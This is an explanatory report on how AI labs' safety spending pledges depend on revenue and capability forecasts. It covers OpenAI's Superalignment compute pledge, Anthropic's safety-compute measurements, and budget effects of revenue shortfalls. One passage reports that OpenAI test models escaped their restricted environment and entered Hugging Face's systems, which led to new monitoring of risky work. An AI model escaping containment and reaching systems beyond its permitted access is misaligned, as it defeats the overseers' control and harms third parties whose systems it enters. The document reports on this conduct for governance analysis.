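# AI Lab Safety Budgets and Commitments That Depend on Revenue and Capability Forecasts

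## How can safety spending depend on a forecast?

AI labs, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, spend part of their budgets on safety, meaning research and systems intended to make those models less likely to cause harm. Some labs have promised this spending in advance, but its size or date often depends on something nobody knows yet, such as next year's revenue, the company's share price, or when a model first becomes able to help someone build a weapon. Such promises involve a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down.

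Forecasts about AI companies can be far off. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was on track to end 2025 with nearly $10 billion in annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) and had told investors that the figure could reach $70 billion by 2028. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company had to file before selling shares to the public. That is $67 billion annualized, close to the 2028 figure more than a year early. Revenue grew faster than projected in this case, and a shortfall would strain a safety budget differently.

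### Three uses for the same chips

Compute means computing power, which in practice is time on specialised chips in data centres. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses. The first is serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and testing better methods. The third is safety research, such as testing a model in thousands of situations to look for bad behaviour, or having one model monitor another as it works.

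The training run that produces a new model can be a small part of a lab's research spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

All of this work draws on the same chips. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. So an hour of chip time used for a safety experiment is an hour that a customer or a capability researcher wanted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). On average, a dollar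 of compute spent on customers brought in nearly seven dollars of sales. Capability research earns nothing right away, but the lab expects it to produce the next model it can sell. The main benefit of safety research is preventing harm, and financial accounts don't measure that benefit.

The way labs divide compute spending between uses changes quickly. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. OpenAI seems to have moved in the other direction. The estimates Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

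Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of research compute during one week in July. Gan points out that this estimate relies on best-effort labels. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research, because some of it makes models more capable.

### Where the money comes from, and why labs commit it early

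Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Labs pay for compute with sales revenue, investors' money, and help from the cloud companies that own many of the chips.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Investors put in another $65 billion in a single round that May, which Anthropic (2026) expected to spend partly on safety research and partly on more compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, have invested in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. These sources of money are not fully independent, because each depends on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing. If that expectation weakened, sales and investment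 could easily fall together.

A lab has to order compute before it sees its revenue, so it must size the order on projected revenue. Someone has to find the power, construct the building and buy the chips, for which demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Forlini reports that Anthropic's compute contracts run from one to twenty years, and that the company has also signed for capacity that won't start until between 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

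Anthropic has committed to spend far more on cloud computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn puts its future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the company owes much of that regardless of how much its customers use. Totals that include leased chips are $750 billion or more. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract and not yet delivered. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", Anthropic wrote in the filing.

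The position is less fragile than it looks from those two numbers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and it can leave some of its contracts early. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

The order in which a lab pays its bills matters for safety. When sales fall short of the forecast, the lab still owes its chip suppliers the same amount, so the quick savings have to come from spending it has not contracted for, such as new hires, outside grants and projects it has yet to start. The lab keeps its chips, and with fewer customers using them, it may even have more compute free for research. A shortfall can therefore affect a safety promise made in dollars quite differently from one made in compute.

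### Four forms of promise

Imagine a lab that forecasts revenue of $20 billion next year and would like to put about $600 million into safety.

A lab could promise to spend a fixed sum on safety, relying on a forecast that it will be able to afford it. For example, a lab that forecasts $20 billion in revenue might promise $600 million, or 3 percent. If only $10 billion comes in, the lab owes 6 percent of its revenue and is more tempted to break the promise because money is tight. If revenue reaches $40 billion, the lab can easily keep its promise, but $600 million is then only 1.5 percent of revenue, and its capability research has probably grown along with its sales.

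A share pledge avoids that problem and brings another. Here the lab promises a stated percentage of some quantity, known as the base: say, 3 percent of revenue. The forecast that matters is the forecast of the base. If it was too high, safety researchers get less than they planned for, although the lab has kept its word. If it was too low, they get more, possibly faster than they can use it well. Spending that rises in good times and falls in bad ones is procyclical:

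- Good year: revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent for safety, $600 million.
- Bad year: revenue of $10 billion, 3 percent for safety, $300 million.

(Countercyclical spending moves the opposite way.) The models that the lab has already released are no less dangerous in the bad year.

The base of a pledge, meaning the quantity its percentage applies to, can matter more than the percentage. By Epoch AI's figures for 2024, a fifth of OpenAI's research compute would have been worth about $1 billion, and a fifth of the compute for its final training runs about $100 million. A pledge based on revenue also needs to define revenue, since different measures can give very different amounts. Anthropic announced annualized revenue above $47 billion in May 2026, but doubling its actual revenue for the first half of that year gives less than $33 billion. A pledge can also fix its base at a particular date.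 OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, so later growth did not increase the amount due.

In an if-then commitment, a lab promises to do something once a stated condition holds, usually without specifying how much it will spend. The measured condition that brings the promise into force is called its trigger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set capability thresholds of this general kind.

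Such a commitment depends on a forecast of when models will reach the threshold and, though this is easier to overlook, a forecast of how long the safeguard takes to build. If models reach the threshold later than expected, a lab that prepared early has paid for protection it does not need yet, while a lab that waited is not required to spend anything until then, perhaps for years. If models reach it sooner than expected, the safeguard is unfinished, and the lab has to either hold back a model it could be selling or release it and break the commitment. Revenue matters here too, because a lab short of money can least afford the delay.

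The lab or its founders could also give company stock to a foundation that pays for safety research. If the company is worth $60 billion, 1 percent of its shares is worth $600 million on the day of the gift. But the research budget depends on the share price when the foundation sells, which has to be forecast. The budget halves if the price does, and the foundation gets a windfall if the price is higher than forecast. The swings can be very large. For example, 1 percent of Anthropic was worth about $1.8 billion at the valuation Fortune gave in December 2025 and nearly $9.7 billion at the one investors accepted the following May. Share prices can also drop well before revenue does, because they reflect what investors expect of many years to come. Once the gift is complete, the company cannot take the shares back, an advantage that a pledge to give them later lacks.

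### Three ways a promise can fail

If a lab pledges a share of its income to safety, the amount it must spend typically shrinks in a downturn. A gift of stock similarly loses value when the share price falls. In both cases researchers have less to work with, but outsiders have no grounds for complaint because the lab has kept its promise. A lab could guard against this with a spending floor, which is a minimum it must spend whatever its income, or with a reserve built up in good years.

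If-then commitments fail when their triggers don't fire or fire too soon. A trigger may never fire because the capability comes late, because the test is too weak to detect it, or because the wording is so loose that the lab can always argue the model falls just short. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, since in all three the safeguard does not come into force. When a trigger fires too soon, outsiders can see it, but the lab has an obligation it cannot yet meet. More money may not help much at that point if the lab needs a technique that nobody has invented. In that case, the useful spending comes before the trigger fires, and if-then commitments often don't cover it.

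A company can also change its mind, even when every forecast was right. Some commitments include an escape clause, a stated condition under which the lab may suspend what it promised, for example if a rival releases an equally capable model without the safeguard. A lab that invokes the clause is acting within its promise, and anyone who read the promise carefully could have anticipated it. Rewriting the promise is different because it changes the terms themselves. All twelve policies that METR compared, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Companies have good reasons to allow updates, since they learn more about the risks as they go, but they can use updates to loosen a policy as well as tighten it.

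When a lab cuts its safety spending, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it has lost interest in safety research or run short of money. The lab can blame weak revenue or a change in priorities, whichever is the real reason, and either explanation will fit the cut without published figures for the base and for what the lab spent out of it.

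## What have AI labs promised to spend on safety, and what did they spend?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge in AI to devote a share of a company's resources to safety. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to an effort to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, led by a new team called Superalignment, within four years. Jan Leike, then head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade and that nobody had a way to control one. Existing methods rely on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

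The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, but OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" meant only chips already running or also chips on order. It also didn't give a schedule for the four years.

One reason to leave the schedule open is that the research plan, if it worked, would need the most compute late. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Until then, the team needed compute for experiments, such as having AI systems help people judge another model's answers, or deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests would detect them.

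It is also hard to tell who was supposed to get the compute. OpenAI announced the new team and the 20 percent together in one sentence, but later in the post it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. The most natural reading is that the compute was for the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that the new team would do most of that work.

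Many people at the time thought the promise was larger than it was. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", which made the 20% sound like a share of all the compute OpenAI would secure over the four years. Leike used a similar shorthand when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

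### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years. Sutskever had just left the company, and Leike had resigned two days after him. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, citing about six people who knew the team's work.

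Kahn's sources said the team got its chips through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total was far below 20 percent. The team of about 25 people did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

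Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", the source explained, or "5% a year for four years". It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. (Those low figures were an example of a possible schedule, and the source did not offer them as a measurement of what the team received.)

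All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Some sources feared losing their jobs. Others feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork. Leike made much the same complaint under his own name, posting after he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

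The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire Altman, and Altman came back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Several also said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument over compute. If so, the public pledge had little effect on how the company allocated chips, and the team had to compete for them each quarter like everyone else.

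OpenAI was growing throughout, so a shortage of money doesn't explain this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. Growth may have made the pledge harder to keep. When a product is selling well and the next model needs training, managers have more uses for every chip, so they give up more by assigning chips to long-term safety research.

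Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work should put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. A lab could reasonably hold that view, but OpenAI had promised the compute for the theoretical work less than a year before its priorities changed.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

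In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20 percent of its secured compute to AI safety over several years and was still upholding this commitment. It added that the compute had always been for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". Altman made the same point in public.

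The 2023 post supports part of that answer, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also named the problem they would work on and kept it separate from the safety of current models. The later wording, "AI safety," covers both, so the compute OpenAI uses to screen ChatGPT conversations for misuse could count toward the 20 percent, even though a company with a popular chatbot has to do some of this screening anyway.

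The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as it now describes it. To check whether it does, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023, how much it has used for safety since then, and which projects it counts.

### How much is a fifth of a frozen base?

If a lab uses 1 unit of compute in the first year of a pledge and its yearly compute grows 2.5-fold each year (an illustrative rate), it uses 1 + 2.5 + 6.25 + 15.6 units, or about 25.4, over four years.

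The table compares three readings of a 20 percent pledge. If the base grows with the lab, safety gets a fifth of each year's compute. If the base is frozen at its first-year level, the lab might owe a fifth of that capacity in each of the four years, which matches "20% each year". Or it might owe that fifth only once, spread over the four years, which matches "5% a year". The percentages in brackets are shares of the compute the lab uses in that year.

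| Year | Total compute | Growing base | Frozen base, 20% each year | Frozen base, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 (20%) | 0.20 (20%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.50 (20%) | 0.20 (8%) | 0.05 (2%) |
| 3 | 6.25 | 1.25 (20%) | 0.20 (3.2%) | 0.05 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 15.6 | 3.13 (20%) | 0.20 (1.3%) | 0.05 (0.3%) |
| All four | 25.4 | 5.08 (20%) | 0.80 (3.2%) | 0.20 (0.8%) |

So a lab that reserves a fifth of its first-year capacity for safety in all four years spends about 3 percent of its total compute on safety. If it instead spreads a fifth of its first year's compute over the four years, it spends less than 1 percent. Someone who believed that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute would have expected more than six times the first amount and about 25 times the second.

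The result depends moderately on the growth rate. If compute doubles each year, the four-year total is 15 units and the two frozen readings come to 5.3 percent and 1.3 percent. If it triples, the total is 40 units and they come to 2 percent and 0.5 percent. Real growth can be even faster. Gan calculates that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, roughly quadrupling over the year.

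A lab could also delay most of the allocation. Suppose it pledges 20 percent of the frozen base in total, gives safety 1 percent of that base in each of the first three years, and gives the remaining 17 percent in the fourth. By then its compute has grown so much that the final allocation is only 1.1 percent of what it uses that year. The lab meets its 20 percent pledge without ever giving safety much more than 1 percent of its current compute.

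In Gan's model of a lab dividing its compute during a period of rapid AI progress, waiting also reduces safety, because safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk. If the lab takes its extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, the best plans start with more than a third of all compute in safety and reduce that share over time. By contrast, OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research would have needed the most compute at the end. But the team's refused requests for compute suggest that it already had experiments to run.

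A safety pledge calculated on a frozen base protects research in a downturn, as a fixed sum would, because the amount owed does not shrink with the lab. OpenAI grew, so this protection did not apply.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute covers only one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. A large training run that starts or finishes in such a short period could change the share noticeably, even if the lab's priorities stay the same. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the leading labs agree to slow down together.

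The 6 percent depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the measurements, says that for outsiders to check the figure, Anthropic would need to publish its category definitions alongside it, and someone would need to rerun the classifier that sorts the work, using a random sample. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An outsider can count chip hours fairly easily, but has to judge which of them were for safety.

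Accounts of the measurements differ on what a second number, 12 percent, refers to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. Park's summary gives it as safety's share of that AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of research overall.

An example shows how much the choice of definition and base can do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, and they include an invented lab to show what a disclosure might look like:

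- Research that makes models more capable: 64 percent of all compute.
- Other research: 4 percent.
- Classifiers that check for misuse: 4 percent.
- Serving customers, including use that later feeds into training: 21 percent.
- Idle chips: 7 percent.

If all of this lab's "other research" is safety research, the lab could truthfully report that it spends 4 percent of its total compute on safety. It could also report 6 percent by counting only research compute, or 8 percent of total compute by including the misuse classifiers. Dean and Larsen count any work with some benefit to capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under a looser definition, some of the 64 percent would count as safety, and the lab's figure would be even higher.

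Anthropic's spending on safety compute can be roughly estimated in the same way. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If exactly 73 percent went to research, and safety got 6 percent of that, safety compute cost about $245 million in the quarter, or a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute bill and about 2 percent of its revenue. The true amount is probably somewhat different, because the 73 percent is a lower bound that also includes free users and internal use, and the 6 percent comes from one week in July that may not represent the preceding quarter. The estimate also excludes salaries.

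Roughly 4 percent of total compute is well below the 20 percent that many people thought OpenAI had promised, but it is more than the pledge would require by now if compute had grown as in the table. In the pledge's fourth year, which began in July 2026, the requirement under the frozen base would be 1.3 percent of total compute or less.

### Why OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring is a different quantity

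By August 2026, OpenAI had started using a new system to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

OpenAI had introduced the monitoring after models under test escaped their restricted environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI also found it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy.

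An overhead of 20 percent means that the monitor uses 20 hours of chip time for every 100 spent on the work it covers. Its share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of the company's other work it covers. That share would be at most 17 percent (20 hours out of every 120) if it covered all of that work, about 9 percent if it covered half, and about 2 percent if it covered a tenth.

Monitoring also differs from the research that OpenAI promised to fund in 2023. It reduces the danger from models that OpenAI is training or running now, and a lab can't safely skip it, but it may teach researchers little about how to control a much more capable model. Spending on monitoring also rises and falls with the amount of risky work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks so that it could harden and test its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training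 run on hold for longer. A pause can lower a lab's spending on monitoring even as it makes the lab safer, because there is less work to monitor and so monitoring needs less compute.

Anthropic also monitors its AI agents. In August 2026, its monitors covered all the agent activity it measured, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week, according to Park. Whether the compute for this is part of the 6 percent again depends on the definitions. OpenAI's monitoring could count toward the 2023 pledge under the wording OpenAI gave the senators.

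### What Anthropic's filing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must file a detailed description of its business and risks, so the filing is a natural place to look for safety spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but this doesn't set any particular amount for safety.

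The filing gives more detail on compute. According to Gan's summary, Anthropic divides its chips among research, model development, serving customers and internal use, with safety not listed separately. Gan assumed a safety share for the model and cited Anthropic's September measurement for comparison, rather than a figure from the filing.

Anthropic's long-term compute contracts oblige it to pay its suppliers but let it decide later how to use the chips. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team likewise had to ask for its share of compute every quarter, even though the company had already secured it. Some chips may be less flexible, however. Gan points to a warning in the filing that Anthropic could be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change.

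Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, because the company wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. Investors who have read that a company will bear large safety costs have less reason to object when it does. If the filing leads investors to expect small costs, a later increase in the safety budget could surprise them.

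### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The measurements so far and the estimates of research spending that Gan compares all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gan's comparison does not include Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although Epoch AI counts xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta among the best-resourced developers. Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could measure the same things.

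Before publishing a figure, Google and Meta would have to make an extra choice about whether to report safety compute as a share of the whole company's compute or only of the lab's research compute. Both run large businesses outside their AI labs, and much of their computing has nothing to do with building frontier models, so the share would look very small on the first basis and much larger on the second. If a company ran safety checks for several products on shared systems, it would also have to decide how much of that cost belongs to the lab.

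### The proposal to spend a third

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, Gan reports. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a budget includes salaries as well as compute, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. Safety teams that need many people and few chips would make up a larger share of a budget than of compute. But the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

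A lab could close the gap within months without cutting capability research if its research compute grows fast enough. With 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, a lab that keeps its total the same would have to cut capability research by 29 percent, from 94 units to about 67, to raise safety to a third. The lab could instead keep capability research at 94 units and give all new research compute to safety, which would reach a third at 47 units, when the total is 141. Growing to 141 units would take about three months if research compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's overall compute spending recently did. After that, capability research could grow again.

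However, three months is a long time in a race with other labs. Safety researchers also probably could not make good use of nearly eight times as much compute that quickly, since they would need more people, more experiments worth running and the software to run them.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how larger safety shares might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its risk levels come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on that example and are not estimates of the real danger. In the baseline, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or 9 percent of research compute (including safety research), and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. If the lab takes compute from customers to raise safety's share of research compute to 23 percent, the chance falls to 58 percent. With a share of about 38 percent, it falls to 41 percent. A one-third share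 is between these last two cases.

Those returns diminish as the share rises. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety at the baseline requires no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If more of the learning requires no dedicated compute, adding compute helps less. Nobody has measured these quantities, so anyone who proposes an exact share, such as a fifth or a third, has to guess at them.

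A target of a third would also give labs a strong reason to relabel their work. For example, methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful to customers. A lab that had to raise its safety share from 6 to 33 percent could get part of the way by reclassifying such projects, without changing how it used its chips. To make this harder, Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify the published figures, and each disclosure to describe a random sample of the projects that the lab has not classed as capability research.

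## What happens to a safety budget when revenue misses its forecast?

OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent less than it had expected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. The sources at least partly blame GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. But OpenAI only released it on November 17, so it can't explain why sales had already stopped growing in October. Competition probably matters more. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that Anthropic released a strong and much cheaper model 19 days after OpenAI's successful September release, and that Google then released several of its own.

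### How large was the miss?

The 20 percent refers to OpenAI's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which must have been about $62.5 billion if $50 billion was a fifth below it. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the company expected a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year. Comparing November's $50 billion with that target would overstate the miss, because OpenAI still had a month to go. The $62.5 billion and $70 billion figures could come from the same plan, because a company growing at a steady rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would pass $62.6 billion at the end of November.

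Several news outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue had already reached $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces that number to an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules, but a pledge of 3 percent of OpenAI's revenue would come to $2.1 billion under Anthropic's method and $1.5 billion under OpenAI's.

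OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualized revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes annualized revenue as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. If so, part of the figure is a forecast.

The miss is very small when measured by revenue earned. A steady $50 billion run rate brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, slightly less than the nearly $13 billion OpenAI expected in the fourth quarter. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts OpenAI's expected revenue for all of 2026 at about $35 billion, some 16 percent more than in an earlier forecast. A safety pledge based on annual revenue would therefore have paid out more than planned, while one based on the November run rate would have paid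 out less.

OpenAI's spending missed its forecast by more than its sales did. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its February forecast was $25 billion. 杨 attributes the cash burn mainly to compute contracts and hardware development, and reports that OpenAI expected its compute agreements to cost about $750 billion through 2030.

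### Has OpenAI cut safety spending?

In early accounts of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, neither Forlini nor Landymore mentions any change to the company's safety staff, safety compute or outside grants. This is weak evidence either way, because both were writing about sales and financing a day after the Wall Street Journal's report, and a company usually needs longer than that to revise a budget.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work earlier in the year. The Financial Times reported that in July it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's revenue still grew by about 50 percent between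 the second and third quarters. Both events came before sales stalled, so neither can be an effect of the miss.

Safety decisions may also have reduced revenue. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On November 30 OpenAI wrote that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 虎嗅网. It is unclear how much of the shortfall the pause explains. Still, the next time OpenAI's safety staff ask for a pause, their managers will remember that sales fell short after this one.

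### How a 20 percent miss becomes a 71 percent cut

Because a lab owes its suppliers the same amount whatever it sells, even a modest miss can squeeze its other budgets hard. Imagine a lab that forecasts $62.5 billion in revenue and has signed contracts that will cost it $45 billion. It expects to have $17.5 billion left for everything else. Then revenue comes in at $50 billion, and the lab has only $5 billion left. (The revenue figures resemble OpenAI's, but the costs are invented.)

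Suppose this lab had planned to spend $1.88 billion on safety, which is 3 percent of its forecast revenue and 10.7 percent of what it expected to have left after contracts. What the safety team gets depends on how the lab wrote the budget:

| In billions of dollars | Forecast | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 62.5 | 50 | −20% |
| Contracted costs | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Left after contracts | 17.5 | 5 | −71% |
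| Safety budget: fixed sum | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Safety budget: 3% of actual revenue | 1.88 | 1.50 | −20% |
| Safety budget: 10.7% of what is left | 1.88 | 0.54 | −71% |

The more of its revenue a lab has committed in advance, the larger the share of its uncommitted money it loses when revenue falls short. This lab's forecast revenue was about 3.6 times the amount it expected to have left (62.5 ÷ 17.5), so each 1 percent of missing revenue removes about 3.6 percent of the uncommitted money. Accountants call this operating leverage. The same miss would have cut the lab's uncommitted money by 38 percent if it had signed only $30 billion of contracts, and would have left nothing if it had signed $50 billion.

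A fixed sum fully protects the safety researchers' funding, at the expense of the lab's other uncontracted work. Safety's share of the uncommitted money would rise from 10.7 percent to 37.5 percent, and the other work would lose 80 percent of its funding, compared with 71 percent if both were cut in proportion. Managers of that other work would have good reason to ask whether the lab still needs to keep its promise. A pledge of 3 percent of revenue would cause only slightly less resentment, because safety would still take 30 percent of the uncommitted money and the other work would lose 78 percent of its funding.

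Few labs would publicly promise safety a share of what is left after contracts are paid. But a safety team with no promise is in much the same position, since it competes for money the lab has not committed. Its cut could easily be more than proportional, because a lab whose sales have stalled will want to protect projects that might restore them. The lab will also be slow to dismiss people it has already hired, so new hiring and outside grants will absorb more of the cut.

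### Can investors' money absorb the miss?

The invented lab pays for everything out of sales, while OpenAI uses investors' money to cover what its sales don't. OpenAI's $750 billion of compute agreements would cost $150 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, which is three times its current revenue run rate. The real payments are probably smaller at first and larger later. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If its run rate stayed $12.5 billion below the outlook for a whole year, the shortfall would use up less than a tenth of that.

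Investors' money also reduces the leverage in the example. If the lab had planned to spend $40 billion from investors in addition to its revenue, it would have expected to have $57.5 billion left after paying for its contracts and ended up with $45 billion. The uncommitted money would fall by 22 percent instead of 71 percent. If the lab also drew another $12.5 billion from its cash, no budget would have to fall.

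This is a strong objection to the idea that a miss of this size forces a lab to cut safety spending. If OpenAI cut its safety budget in the next few months, it would be by choice, because it could afford to maintain it.

A longer stall could use up most of OpenAI's cash. The company expects about $105 billion in revenue and another $40 billion of cash burn in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). If revenue stayed at $50 billion all year and costs did not fall, the burn would be $95 billion, and most of the cash would be gone by the end of the year. Serving fewer customers than planned would save some money, but not on compute already under contract. In July, before the latest increase in cash burn, the company projected that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. That is more than twice what it now holds, so it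 is counting on investors or lenders for the rest.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March, according to *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026). In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it has since lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion. Dina adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

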